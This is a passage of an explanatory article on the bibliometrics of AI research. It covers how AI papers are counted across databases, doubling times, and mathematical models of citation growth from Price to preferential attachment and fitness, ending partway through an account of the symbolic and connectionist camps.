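# The growth of AI research papers and their citation graph

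## What a citation graph is and how AI papers are counted

Artificial intelligence (AI) has been a research field since the 1950s, and researchers now publish hundreds of thousands of papers on it every year. Nearly every paper lists earlier papers it draws on, and these lists link the papers into a growing network. Measuring research by counting papers, authors and citations is called bibliometrics.

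Governments use counts of AI papers to compare countries, universities use them to judge researchers, and some people use them to gauge how fast AI is advancing. The *AI Index Report 2026*, the latest yearly survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, cautions that the number of publications does not measure their quality. The counts also disagree. The report counts about 258,000 AI papers for 2024, two and a half times the number for 2013. On arXiv, the website where AI researchers post preprints (papers made public before or without peer review), the number of AI papers grew more than sixfold in five years. Most of the gap comes from decisions about what to count, which are easier to follow in a very small example.

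### A graph of six papers

A citation graph is a network in which each paper is a point and each reference is an arrow from the citing paper to the cited one. Take six papers, A to F, in order of publication:

| Paper | Refers to | Receives citations from | Citations received |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | B, C, D, F | 4 |
| B | A | D, E, F | 3 |
| C | A | E | 1 |
| D | A, B | F | 1 |
| E | B, C | none | 0 |
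| F | A, B, D | none | 0 |

There are nine arrows, so the six papers make nine references and receive nine citations. In a closed set the two totals always match, because they are the same arrows counted from either end. But a single paper's references and citations can differ in number. F's reference list is final on the day F appears, while its citations can only come later. E and F have no citations because nobody has had time to cite them, which is why a raw citation count favours old papers.

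Two papers are co-cited when a later paper cites both. D and F both cite A and B, so A and B have a co-citation count of two. E also links B to C, and F links D to both A and B. No paper has yet cited both C and D. Papers that are often cited together usually belong to the same line of work, even if neither cites the other, so bibliometricians use co-citation to map schools of thought.

The Gini coefficient, which statisticians first applied to incomes, measures how unevenly citations are distributed among papers. It is 0 when all papers have the same number of citations and nearly 1 when one of many papers has them all. It equals the average difference in citations between two papers, divided by twice the mean number of citations per paper. Over all 36 ordered pairs of the six papers, including each paper paired with itself, the average difference is 58/36, or 1.61. The mean is 1.5 citations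 per paper, so the coefficient is 1.61/3, or 0.54. If the five later papers had all cited only A, it would be 5/6, or 0.83, the highest value possible for six papers. For *n* papers, the maximum is (*n* − 1)/*n*.

All of these numbers depend on which papers the database holds and how it lists them, so they can change even when researchers have cited the same papers. Suppose the database lacks E, perhaps because E is in Chinese. Then C loses its only citation and its link to B, and the Gini coefficient of the remaining five papers rises to 0.57. If the database has E but lists B twice, as a preprint and as a conference paper, and credits one of B's three citations to the preprint, the coefficient falls to 0.51 and B looks less important than it is.

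### The databases

No database holds every AI paper. OpenAlex, a free catalogue that the nonprofit OurResearch launched in 2022, comes closest. It holds over 260 million publications, according to the appendix to Stanford HAI's 2026 report. It gathers records automatically, and their quality is uneven. Some records have contradictory information about whether a work is a journal article or a conference paper. Many also lack the authors' institutions, and the share of AI papers with no known country rose from 20.7% for 2023, as given in Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), to 39.3% for 2024.

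DBLP is a bibliography of computer science, with about 3.6 million conference papers and 3 million journal papers. Its editors check the records, and other projects use it to correct theirs. But it leaves out AI papers in medical or physics journals. It also has no abstracts, so software that sorts its papers by subject must rely mostly on titles.

arXiv holds whatever authors choose to post. Its dates are exact and a month's total is complete when the month ends, which is true of no other source here. But it misses authors who do not post, and its own records contain no citation links, so anyone who wants a graph of arXiv papers has to take the arrows from elsewhere.

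Web of Science is a subscription index from the company Clarivate. Its editors choose which journals to admit. Its Core Collection has no preprints and covers conferences less fully than journals, a serious gap because AI researchers publish much of their best work at conferences. Scopus, from the publisher Elsevier, is a similar product. It held 70 million peer-reviewed items from more than 5,000 publishers, according to Stanford HAI's *2021 AI Index Report* (2021).

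Semantic Scholar is a free search engine from the Allen Institute for AI. Its software extracts references from the text of papers, so it misses references in papers whose full text it cannot get and garbles some of those it extracts.

Many older studies use the Microsoft Academic Graph, which held more than 225 million publications in late 2019. Microsoft shut it down at the end of 2021. OpenAlex took over its data, but a study that starts with one and continues with the other changes data sources partway through.

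### Deciding which papers are about AI

The simplest way to pick out the AI papers in a database is to search for words. To count AI papers in the natural sciences, Stanford HAI searched Web of Science for seven terms, including "machine learning", "neural network" and "generative AI", and kept only documents labelled as articles. Anyone with a subscription can repeat the search. But in neuroscience, one of the fields covered, "neural network" also matches papers about living neurons. And a list that includes "generative AI" but not "expert system", a popular term in the 1980s, finds recent papers more easily than old ones, which makes growth look steeper than it was.

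Authors choose a subject category when they submit a paper to arXiv. The 2021 AI Index counted seven of these categories as AI: artificial intelligence, computation and language, computer vision, neural and evolutionary computing, robotics, and two for machine learning, one under computer science and one under statistics. The count includes all papers in the robotics category, even those that mechanical engineers would consider part of their own field.

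Counting by venue means counting every paper at a chosen list of conferences. The count is exact but leaves out papers published elsewhere. People often combine this method with keywords. For its figures on responsible AI, Stanford HAI searched the papers of six conferences for terms such as "fairness" and "privacy". Human checkers then reviewed the ambiguous matches ("bias" has a statistical meaning as well as a social one), and a language model checked the others using their titles and abstracts.

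The remaining method is to use a trained classifier. Researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy institute at Georgetown University, trained machine learning models on arXiv's subject tags and ran them on papers from many sources. The models look for papers similar to those tagged as AI on arXiv, so their results depend on how arXiv defines AI. Our World in Data's *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2026), which presents the CSET figures, notes that the models need an English title or abstract and that many Chinese journals are missing from the underlying sources. Six months earlier, Our World in Data's *Scholarly publications in artificial intelligence* (2025) had described a CSET series that covered papers in both English and Chinese, so a series from one provider can change its scope between updates. Our World in Data calculates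 world totals by adding up the country counts, and a paper counts once for each country where one of its authors works, so a paper with authors in three countries can be counted three times.

The classifiers used to identify AI papers make mistakes, and the people who compile the counts seldom publish the error rate. One exception is the Scopus dataset in the 2021 AI Index, where a change of method raised accuracy from 80% to 84%.

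### How the AI Index reaches 258,000

The 2026 AI Index starts its count from the papers that OpenAlex classifies as computer science. OpenAlex uses its own model to sort papers into about 4,500 topics, based on each paper's title, abstract, journal name and citation links.

The next filter is the CSO Classifier, a program that matches papers to the Computer Science Ontology, a map of about 15,000 research topics, 2,369 of them in AI. It first looks for topic names in the title and abstract. Then it uses word embeddings, lists of numbers that place words of similar meaning close together, to find related topics that the text does not name. Finally, it merges the results, removes topics that do not fit with the others, and adds the broader areas above those that remain. A paper on object detection can therefore be classed under computer vision and AI without using either phrase. Unlike CSET's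 models, the program relies on the ontology instead of learning from labelled examples.

The compilers tell journal articles from conference papers by matching the records to DBLP, first by digital identifier and then by title and year. They date each paper by its latest version, so a preprint from 2022 that reached a journal in 2024 counts as a 2024 paper. If a 2023 paper cites that preprint, the arrow in the citation graph points forward in time.

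Using this method, Stanford HAI counts roughly 102,000 English-language AI papers for 2013 and 258,000 for 2024. The 2024 figure is 6.3% higher than the 2023 figure and makes up 40.9% of all computer science papers in OpenAlex.

The number is probably too low because the method starts from computer science and so excludes, for instance, social scientists who use AI in their research. Stanford HAI acknowledged this in 2025, when it first used the method. The newest year is the least reliable. Databases can take until the middle of a year to catch up with the year before, so the 2025 edition stopped at 2023. There are signs that the 2024 data were still incomplete when the 2026 edition came out. Besides the jump in papers without a country, AI's share of computer science papers fell from 41.8% to 40.9%. Incomplete records seem a likelier cause than the rest of computer science growing faster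 than AI in a year when generative AI was so widespread. The split by venue is also unreliable. The text of the 2026 report gives journals 62.8% of the papers, but its chart shows 124,000 journal papers, about 48% of the total.

### Doubling time

The usual way to compare growth across different counts is the doubling time, which is how long a quantity takes to become twice as large at its current rate. If a count grows from N0 to N1 over t years by the same percentage each year, then N1 = N0 × 2^(t/T), where T is the doubling time. Take logarithms and solve for T:

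T = t ln 2 / ln(N1/N0)

For the AI Index, t is 11 years and N1/N0 is 258,000/102,000, or 2.53. The doubling time is 11 × 0.693 / 0.928, or about 8.2 years, which is growth of about 8.8% a year.

A doubling time assumes steady growth, which is a poor assumption over short periods, so it means little without the years it covers. The AI Index count rose by 19.7% in 2023, and at that rate it would double in 3.9 years. At the 6.3% rate of 2024, it would take 11.3 years.

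### What a change of source does

The AI Index has changed its source several times, so comparing its editions shows how much the count of AI papers depends on sources and methods. The 2021 edition drew on Scopus, the Microsoft Academic Graph and arXiv. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023) used CSET's data and showed AI papers in English and Chinese rising from 200,000 in 2010 to almost 500,000 in 2021. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) also used CSET, which had since changed both its sources and its way of classifying papers. It counted 242,290 papers for 2022, up 1.1% on the year before. That implies about 240,000 for 2021, less than half the previous edition's figure, though a footnote describes the differences as slight.

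In 2025 the editors switched to OpenAlex, the CSO Classifier and English-only papers, and counted 242,740 AI papers for 2023. That was nearly a fifth more than the roughly 203,000 in the OpenAlex series for 2022. CSET had found some 40,000 more papers than that for 2022, a total within 500 of the new figure for 2023, so combining the two editions' counts would make AI research appear not to have grown between 2022 and 2023.

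The formula gives these doubling times for the different series:

| Edition | Papers counted | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI, 2021 | Scopus, peer-reviewed | nearly 12-fold, 2000–2019 | 5.3 years |
| Stanford HAI, 2021 | Microsoft Academic Graph, journals | 5.4-fold, 2000–2020 | 8.2 years |
| Stanford HAI, 2021 | Microsoft Academic Graph, conferences | 1.09-fold, 2010–2019 | 72 years |
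| Stanford HAI, 2021 | arXiv, seven categories | 5,478 to 34,736, 2015–2020 | 1.9 years |
| Stanford HAI, 2023 | CSET | 200,000 to almost 500,000, 2010–2021 | 8.3 years |
| Stanford HAI, 2024 | CSET, new method | 88,000 to 242,290, 2010–2022 | 8.2 years |
| Stanford HAI, 2025 | OpenAlex, CSO Classifier | 102,000 to 242,740, 2013–2023 | 8.0 years |
| Stanford HAI, 2026 | OpenAlex, CSO Classifier | 102,000 to 258,000, 2013–2024 | 8.2 years |

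The totals in the last four rows differ by a factor of two, but their doubling times are nearly the same because the formula uses only the ratio N1/N0. A database that misses half of all AI papers still gives the right doubling time if it misses half every year, but the result is distorted if the missing share changes over time.

Indexing lag is a gap of that kind, since it lowers the count for the last year only, but it has little effect on growth measured over a long period. If OpenAlex still lacked a tenth of the papers from 2024, the true total would be about 287,000 and the doubling time 7.4 years instead of 8.2. If AI papers had doubled every two years from 102,000 in 2013, there would have been 4.6 million in 2024.

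The arXiv row is so different mainly because its count depends on both how many AI papers researchers write and what share of them they post to arXiv, and both were rising in the 2010s. The 2021 AI Index noted that AI researchers had taken to posting their work before peer review. A paper that would have appeared only in conference proceedings in 2012 was quite likely to be on arXiv as well by 2020, which raised the arXiv count without any additional research. The often-quoted estimate that AI papers double every 23 months also comes from arXiv, so it is affected in the same way.

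The mix of subjects also affects measured growth. A large share of the papers in arXiv's AI categories are on machine learning, the part of the field that grew fastest, whereas the AI Index total also includes older areas that have stopped growing. Papers on knowledge-based systems, for example, fell from about 21,800 in 2023 to 20,600 in 2024.

Counts that rely on journals can miss the growth of arXiv almost entirely. Only about 5,000 of CSET's 242,290 papers for 2022 are labeled preprints, although arXiv's seven categories had already received 34,736 papers two years earlier. Many of those papers presumably appear in CSET's data under the journal or conference that later published them. OpenAlex, by contrast, assigns 62,500 of its AI papers from 2024 to repositories such as arXiv, about as many as to conferences. Some of these will be reclassified as conference or journal papers as the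 records are updated. None of the series runs past 2024, so they exclude the much larger arXiv and conference totals of 2026.

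## From 1963: mathematical models of how a literature and its citations grow

A doubling time measures how fast a literature grows but doesn't explain why. In the 1960s Derek de Solla Price, a physicist who became a historian of science at Yale University, began looking for the rules behind the growth of science and the spread of citations. Most later models of citation graphs build on his work.

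### Exponential growth and its ceiling

In an early study, Price counted the papers in one branch of mathematics and found that their total grew exponentially from about 1760 to 1880. He extended the pattern to science as a whole in his 1963 book *Little Science, Big Science*. According to Pendlebury's *Science's Go-Go Growth*, Price found that the number of scientific journals had doubled every 10 to 15 years since the early 18th century.

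Exponential growth means that a literature adds papers in proportion to its size, so most of it is always recent. Price's best-known remark, on the first page of the book (reissued in 1986 as *Little Science, Big Science ... and Beyond*), was that 80 to 90% of all the scientists who ever lived are alive now. This follows from the doubling time. If the number of new scientists doubles every 15 years and a scientist lives for 45 years after starting work, three doublings fit into that span, so only one scientist in eight started earlier and the other 87.5% are alive. By the same arithmetic, if AI papers double every 8.2 years, as the AI Index figures suggest, 57% of all AI papers date from the last ten years. At the 1.9-year doubling time of arXiv's AI categories between 2015 and 2020, the share would be 97%.

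Price did not think exponential growth could last. If science grew by another two orders of magnitude, he wrote, there would be "two scientists for every man, woman, child, and dog". He expected growth to follow an S-shaped logistic curve, which starts out exponential and then flattens. The growth rate on this curve is r(1 − N/C), where r is the initial rate, N is the size of the literature and C is the ceiling. In *Regular Patterns in the Organization of Science* (1965), Price dated the start of the slowdown to around 1950 in the United States, the Soviet Union and several European countries. He calculated that growth takes about three doubling times to go from unrestricted to the ceiling, however high the ceiling is. Growth in those countries would therefore break down between about 1980 and 1995, though developing countries might keep the world total growing as before.

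In an article excerpted in Digital Scholarship's *The Price of Big Science*, Caroline Wagner and Dae Joong Kim concluded that scientific publishing was still growing exponentially, contrary to Price's forecast. *Growth rates of modern science* (Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz, 2020) fitted a single statistical model to four databases: Web of Science, Scopus, Microsoft Academic and Dimensions. It estimated that the literature has grown by 4.10% a year since the beginnings of modern science, doubling every 17.3 years, whereas Price had worked with about 7%, or a doubling every ten years. A curve of five segments, each with its own growth rate, fitted their data best, and the breaks between segments matched events such as industrialization and the Second World War.

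The number of AI papers has grown at about twice the long-run rate for science as a whole. The AI Index count rose by 153% between 2013 and 2024, while a literature growing at 4.10% a year would have gained 56%. The comparison is rough because the 4.10% is an average over centuries and the AI figure covers only eleven years. Bornmann and colleagues also fitted the running total of all papers instead of the yearly number, but under steady exponential growth both increase by the same percentage each year.

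Single fields follow Price's curves much less reliably than science as a whole does. Teli and Dutta (2020), in *Revisiting De Solla Price*, collected 198 studies of how the literature had grown in more than 50 individual subjects. About 35% reported exponential growth and 15% logistic growth, while 31% found no definite pattern. AI's curve is also hard to identify because logistic growth looks exponential until the ceiling is fairly near. On a logistic curve, a literature at a tenth of its ceiling still grows at 90% of the rate it would have without one. That difference is far too small to detect in AI paper counts, which shift by more than that when a database changes its methods.

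### Who cites whom

Price's "Networks of Scientific Papers", published in *Science* in 1965, turned from the number of papers to the citations between them. He used the 1961 edition of the Science Citation Index, then a new product from Eugene Garfield's Institute for Scientific Information. He estimated that for every 100 papers already in a field, researchers would publish seven new ones in a year, with about 15 references each. That makes 105 references, so the average old paper receives slightly more than one citation a year. In one year, about 49% of existing papers received exactly one citation, 35% received none, and about 1% received six or more. Among the papers with many citations, the number with *n* citations fell roughly as *n* to the power −2.5 or −3.

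In *Regular Patterns* he used this bookkeeping to explain growth. He reasoned that because the average paper receives one citation a year and a new paper needs about 12 references, old papers lead to new ones at about 8% a year. This is circular, because in any closed literature the citations per existing paper each year equal the growth rate multiplied by the references per paper, whatever the growth rate. The identity is still useful for comparing fields. If each new paper makes 30 references to its own field's literature, existing papers receive an average of 1.2 citations a year in a field growing at 4.1% a year, and 2.6 in one growing at 8.8%, as AI has.

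Price also found that, going back from 1961, citations to old papers halved every 13.5 years. He took this to reflect the growth of the literature. Papers less than about 15 years old were cited more than this pattern would predict, with up to about six times as many citations per paper. He called the excess "immediacy" and concluded that about half of all references tie new papers to a "research front" of recent work.

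Griffith (1988), in *Derek Price's Puzzles*, re-examined the question with later data. For papers up to 50 years old, he found that citations fell by about 10% with each additional year of age, and that growth of the literature accounted for roughly half of the decline. In some fast-moving areas, citations fell by as much as 40% a year.

Growth alone makes reference lists look recent. If AI researchers picked references at random from everything published so far, and the literature doubled every 8.2 years, half of their references would be to papers less than 8.2 years old. At arXiv's growth rate in the late 2010s, half would be less than two years old. A reference list full of new papers is therefore weak evidence that researchers have forgotten the old ones, unless one first subtracts the effect of growth. By 1976 Price himself doubted the immediacy effect: "Most citations are to recent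 papers because most papers are recent".

### Cumulative advantage

The 1965 paper left open whether a paper with more citations is more likely to receive the next one. In *A General Theory of Bibliometric and Other Cumulative Advantage Processes* (1976), Price assumed that it is and worked out the resulting distribution of citations.

Suppose that each new paper makes *m* references to earlier papers, and that each reference goes to a paper with probability proportional to that paper's citations plus one. Without the "plus one", a paper with no citations could never get its first. Price's justification was that publication counts as a paper's first success. Lack of citation carries no penalty beyond the lack itself. (He wrote *m* for the reciprocal of the quantity used here.)

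Let *N* be the number of papers and p(k) the share of them with *k* citations. References and citations balance, so the average paper has *m* citations, and the weights of all papers, each k + 1, add up to N(m + 1). The papers with *k* citations have a combined weight of N p(k)(k + 1). Of the *m* references in a new paper, the number that go to them is on average

m(k + 1) p(k) / (m + 1)

Each of these references moves one paper from *k* citations to k + 1. Likewise, references to papers with k − 1 citations move papers up into the group with *k*. Once the shares have settled down, adding one paper to the literature must increase the number of papers with *k* citations by exactly p(k). Arrivals minus departures therefore give

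p(k) = [m/(m + 1)] × [k p(k − 1) − (k + 1) p(k)]

Multiply both sides by (m + 1)/m, which is 1 + 1/m, and collect the terms in p(k):

p(k) = p(k − 1) × k / (k + 2 + 1/m)

For large *k* the last factor is close to 1 − (2 + 1/m)/k. In a power law, where p(k) is proportional to k^(−a), the ratio of each term to the one before it is close to 1 − a/k. The tail of the distribution is therefore a power law with exponent 2 + 1/m.

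Papers with no citations need a separate equation because papers enter this group by being published. Each new paper adds one to the group, and its references remove [m/(m + 1)] p(0) from it, which gives p(0) = (m + 1)/(2m + 1).

With one reference per paper, the exponent is 3. Then 67% of papers have no citations, 17% have one and 7% have two. Papers with at least 200 citations are a quarter as common as those with at least 100. With ten references per paper, close to the number of journal references Price found in an average article, the exponent is 2.1. Then 52% of papers have no citations, 17% have one and 8% have two. The tail is much heavier, because papers with at least 200 citations are nearly half as common as those with at least 100.

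Price tested the formula on citation indexes covering different lengths of time. He treated a shorter index as having a smaller *m*, because papers collect fewer citations in less time. In one year the average paper receives about one citation, so the formula gives an exponent of 3. The 1967 index, with 1.9 million papers, gave 3.2. For a quarter of a year the formula gives 6, and he measured 5.3. For five years it gives about 2.2, and he measured 2.1. This is good agreement for a model with a single parameter, although the quarterly and five-year figures came from hand counts of only about 6,000 papers each.

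The growth rate does not appear in the exponent. A field that doubles every two years and one that doubles every 17 end up with the same citation distribution if their reference lists are equally long, so faster growth does not by itself make AI citations more unequal. Growth does change how quickly a paper accumulates citations. Price calculated that at 7% growth a paper needs about 14 earlier successes before it attracts one new citation a year. At AI's 8.8% it needs about 11, and at the 44% a year implied by the arXiv doubling time it needs two or three.

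Price saw that if papers gained citations only through earlier ones, their counts would grow too slowly at first. This could not explain the early rise of the most cited paper of Price's day, Oliver Lowry's 1951 paper on measuring protein, which received 29,655 citations between 1961 and 1972. Price supposed that researchers judge a paper soon after it appears and give it a first pulse of citations. He thought the size of this pulse mostly determines the paper's later citation history, but he did not include it in his equations.

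They also predict too many citations for the most-cited paper. With a million papers and ten references per paper, it would have about 300,000 citations, from nearly a third of the literature. Price estimated that about four papers in every thousand had cited Lowry's.

### Preferential attachment

In 1999 the physicists Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert arrived at a similar rule while studying networks ranging from the World Wide Web to power grids. They called it preferential attachment, the name now in general use. In their model, as Perc (2014) describes it in his review *The Matthew effect in empirical data*, nodes join a network one at a time, and each links to existing nodes with a probability proportional to the number of links those nodes already have.

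For citations, Barabási and Albert's model differs from Price's mainly in counting links in both directions. A new paper with *m* references already has *m* links, so its weight is its citations plus *m*, instead of plus one. With a weight of k + a, Price's derivation gives an exponent of 2 + a/m. Price's choice of a = 1 gives 2 + 1/m, while a = m gives 3, however long the reference lists are. The table shows the effect of this change.

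| Model | References per paper | Exponent | Papers with no citations | Papers with 100 or more | Top paper in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 1 | 3 | 67% | 0.02% | about 1,400 citations |
| Price | 10 | 2.1 | 52% | 0.65% | about 300,000 citations |
| Barabási and Albert | 10 | 3 | 17% | 0.90% | about 10,500 citations |

The Barabási–Albert rule gives new papers a better start and keeps the top paper to about 1% of the literature, which is much closer to Lowry's share. But Perc explains that only strictly linear attachment gives a power law. If a paper's chance of a new citation rises more slowly than its citation count, the largest hubs disappear. If it rises faster, one paper eventually links to nearly all the others. Researchers can test for linearity by grouping papers by their current citations and measuring how many more each group gains in the next period. A power law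 in the final distribution does not by itself show preferential attachment, since many other processes also produce one.

Both models favour old papers, which is their most obvious failure for AI. Under the Barabási–Albert rule, a paper's links grow on average with the square root of the number of papers. A paper published one doubling time ago, about eight years for AI, would now have 1.4 times the links it started with. If it started with ten references, that is about four citations. It would have almost no chance of getting thousands, yet the best-known AI papers of the past decade have tens of thousands. Ke (2012), in *A Fitness Model for Scholarly Impact Analysis*, called preferential attachment only a partial account for this sort of reason. Some papers compete better for citations than others, and the model does not account for that difference.

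### Reference lists that grow with the literature

Price, Barabási and Albert all held the number of references per paper fixed while they worked out how citations spread. In 2005 the computer scientists Jure Leskovec, Jon Kleinberg and Christos Faloutsos tested this assumption on growing networks, among them the citation graphs of two areas of high-energy physics on arXiv. They found that the number of references, *e*, grows as a power of the number of papers, *n*:

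e is proportional to n^a

If a = 1, the average number of references per paper stays constant, and if a = 2, the average paper cites a fixed fraction of all earlier papers. The fitted values were 1.68 for theoretical high-energy physics and 1.56 for high-energy physics phenomenology, the branch that connects theory to experiments. References per paper grow as n^(a − 1), so each time the theory literature doubled, its average paper made 1.6 times as many references to other papers in the set. Leskovec and his colleagues called this growth densification.

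They also found that as these networks grew, distances shrank, measured by the number of steps along the links within which 90% of connected pairs of papers lie. In the Barabási–Albert model, distances instead grow slowly, in proportion to ln N / ln ln N, according to the summary in Zhang (2022), *Growth Rates of Knowledge*. By that formula, the typical distance should rise by about a quarter as a network grows from 10,000 papers to a million. Densification could explain why distances shrank, since every extra reference is a possible shortcut between two parts of the literature.

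Part of the measured densification may come from gaps in the database. arXiv opened in 1991, and its early papers mostly cited journal articles that were not on it, so a graph of arXiv papers leaves out those citations. As arXiv grew, it included more of the papers being cited, which would make the graph denser even if reference lists stayed the same length. A graph of AI papers on arXiv would have the same problem, because many AI researchers started posting there only in the 2010s.

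The power law cannot hold indefinitely. At an exponent of 1.68, the average reference list would become 110 times longer as a literature grew from a thousand papers to a million. If AI papers followed the law and doubled every 8.2 years, the average reference list would double about every 12 years. At arXiv's growth rate in the late 2010s, it would double in less than three. Price's theory implied a much slower increase of about 0.7 references per paper for each doubling of the literature. Zhang, in what he describes as an evolving document, found that references per paper in the Microsoft Academic Graph have risen roughly linearly over time. While the number of papers grows nearly exponentially, a linear rise adds a roughly constant number of references per paper with each doubling, which is the form of growth Price expected.

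If reference lists in AI grow longer, the average paper receives more citations without attracting more attention, and citation totals from different decades are not comparable. Longer lists also change scores of how disruptive a paper is. Under Price's formula, they lower the exponent towards 2, so citations become more concentrated, whereas under the Barabási–Albert rule the exponent stays at 3.

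### Ageing and fitness

The model in *Quantifying Long-Term Scientific Impact* (Wang, Song and Barabási, 2013) deals best with the quick success of new papers. It adds ageing and fitness to preferential attachment. Ageing means that interest in a paper fades as others absorb its ideas. Fitness is a number for each paper that represents how strongly researchers respond to it. A paper's chance of a new citation is proportional to its fitness, times its citations so far, times an age factor that rises and then declines slowly. The age factor is log-normal, meaning it is a bell curve in the logarithm of time.

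This gives a simple formula for lifetime citations. In the solved model, the number of a paper's citations plus *m* grows at a proportional rate of λ times the age factor, where λ is the paper's fitness relative to the competition. The age factor adds up to 1 over a paper's whole life, so the natural logarithm of (citations + m) increases by λ in total. A paper starts with no citations, and its lifetime total is therefore

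c∞ = m(e^λ − 1)

Wang and colleagues set *m* to 30 throughout. A paper with λ = 1 ends up with 51.5 citations, one with λ = 2 with 192 and one with λ = 3 with 573. The exponential comes from preferential attachment, which turns modest differences in fitness into large differences in citations. Below λ = 0.25, or about 8.5 lifetime citations, preferential attachment makes no noticeable difference. The formula does not include how early a paper peaks or how fast it fades, so papers with the same λ end up with the same number of citations whether they start slowly or quickly.

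To check this last result, Wang and colleagues took papers with λ near 1 from three journals of very different prestige, *Cell*, *PNAS* and *Physical Review B*. The *Cell* papers had more citations in the first few years, but after 20 years the three groups had similar totals. By contrast, papers with equal citations two years after publication later diverged. In a second test, the team used the first five years of citations to estimate the parameters of papers published in the *Physical Review* journals in the 1960s. After 30 years, 93.5% of the papers had totals within the predicted range. A wide enough range would include most totals, but three older growth models (the logistic, Bass and Gompertz models) did far worse, underestimating more than half of the papers by over two standard deviations. *A SIR epidemic model for citation dynamics* (2020), which treats citation as an infection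 spreading among researchers, still called the combination of attachment, fitness and ageing probably the most successful model of its kind.

Fitness is inferred from citations, so it cannot explain them. It summarizes how the research community responded to a paper, which can have a high λ because it is important or because its authors are famous. The model also does not account for revivals of interest in old papers. Wang and colleagues give the example of Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi's work on random graphs, whose citations surged four decades after it was published, when network science emerged.

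The model is hard to apply to AI because it treats the growth rate of the literature as the same for all papers and all years. A paper's relative fitness λ equals its fitness multiplied by this growth rate and divided by a normalizing constant. In the AI Index, the yearly growth of AI papers fell from 19.7% to 6.3% between 2023 and 2024. Late records may explain part of the drop, but AI's growth is still far from the steady rate that the formula needs.

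Faster growth in a literature raises the average number of citations per paper, even if the papers are no better. Suppose every paper makes 30 references, all to papers exactly four years older. If the literature does not grow, each paper receives 30 citations on average. If it grows at 4.1% a year, the rate for all science, the papers that cite a given year's output outnumber it by 17%, and the average is 35. The average is 42 at the AI Index's 8.8% and 129 if the literature doubles every 1.9 years. An AI paper from a boom year therefore has an advantage over an equally good paper in a slower-growing field, but AI papers from just before a slowdown would lose part of that advantage.

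### How fields rise and fall

All the models so far treat a literature as one body, but AI papers have shifted among subfields as some became fashionable and others faded. Singh, Barme and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields*, looked for a common shape in such shifts. They sorted 1.46 million arXiv papers posted up to 2018 into fields, using the subject tags that authors choose. arXiv as a whole doubled every six years, so they measured each field by its share of the year's papers instead of its number of papers.

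The shape they fitted was a Gumbel curve, which statisticians use for the extremes of random processes, such as the highest flood of a year. If *t* is the time since a field's first paper, *p* the time of its peak, *w* the width of the curve and z = (t − p)/w, the field's share follows

G(t) = (1/w) e^(−z) e^(−e^(−z))

The curve rises steeply and falls slowly. The share is about 1% of its maximum two widths before the peak and 32% two widths after it. The curve fitted 66 of the 72 fields in the analysis.

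Singh and colleagues put all the fields on one timescale so they could compare papers at the same stage of different fields. Papers from the beginning of a field had two authors on average and combined distant subjects, while those from its late decline had 4.5 authors. Papers from the adoption stage, before the peak, received the most citations. This fits preferential attachment, since those papers are early enough to gain from the field's later growth. Singh and colleagues suggest another explanation, that foundational papers draw people into the field.

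These results mostly leave out the AI boom. The sample includes only fields with a single peak at least three years before the data ended, so fields still rising in 2018 were excluded. Its largest computer science field was computational complexity, the study of how difficult problems are for computers to solve, even though far more arXiv papers were about machine learning and computer vision. Because the sample includes only fields that had already declined, it cannot show that every field declines.

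arXiv's mix of authors also changed. Physicists were there first, and computer scientists came later in large numbers. A physics field could lose share only because other people had joined the site, with no physicist losing interest. And because the total grows so fast, a falling share is compatible with a growing literature. When arXiv doubles every six years, a field whose share shrinks by 10% a year still publishes about 1% more papers each year.

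## 1950s to 2010s: what AI papers cited and the two camps they formed

AI was 35 years old when arXiv opened in 1991, so the record of its early literature comes from conference proceedings, journal indexes and databases compiled later. That literature was small. In *On the Evolution of A.I. and Machine Learning*, Audibert, Lemos and colleagues (2023) counted 63 papers at the first International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) in 1969. Researchers at the time had few earlier AI papers to cite and often cited work from other fields.

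### References into and out of AI

*The Evolution of Citation Graphs in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Frank, Wang and colleagues, 2019) used the Microsoft Academic Graph to follow references between AI and other disciplines from 1950 onwards. Early AI researchers had strong links to philosophy, geography and art, while later ones cited mathematics and computer science most strongly. The link to philosophy is the easiest to explain, since Alan Turing's 1950 paper on whether machines can think appeared in the philosophy journal *Mind*. The links to geography and art are more surprising, but there were so few AI papers that a handful of references could produce a strong link.

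In the other direction, the social sciences did not increase their references to AI in proportion to the growing number of AI papers. To do so, they would have had to double those references each time AI's output doubled, about every eight years at the AI Index rate, so they could have cited AI more each year without matching that growth.

Frank and colleagues suggested that social scientists were missing AI research because AI researchers had come to prefer their own conferences to journals and more of the work came from industry. Companies also replaced universities at the centre of the citation network, and today they write many of the most-cited AI papers. These changes happened over the same period, so the citation data alone cannot show that one caused the other.

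### The symbolic and connectionist camps

AI researchers disagreed about how to build an intelligent machine. The symbolic approach treats thinking as manipulating symbols according to rules. An expert system, for example, stores a specialist's knowledge as if-then statements and draws conclusions from them. The connectionist approach treats thinking as the result of many simple units working together in a neural network, which learns from examples by adjusting the strength of the connections between units.

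*Neurons Spike Back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) describes how "artificial intelligence" came to mean the symbolic camp's work. John McCarthy, who coined the term in the 1950s, later wrote that he had partly wanted to get away from cybernetics, the study of feedback and control in which neural networks originated. Between 1964 and 1974, a small group at MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford received 75% of the money that the US Air Force and ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent on AI. In 1969 two members of the group, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, proved that a single-layer network cannot compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Funders withdrew from neural networks, and the researchers who kept working on them did so mostly outside AI.

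To see whether this split appears in citations, Cardon and his co-authors collected the 27,656 publications in Web of Science that mentioned "artificial intelligence" as of February 2018. They took the 100 authors these publications cite most and linked those who regularly appear in the same reference lists, which is co-citation applied to authors instead of papers. They then ran an algorithm that looks for communities, or groups with many links inside them and few between them, and it found two.

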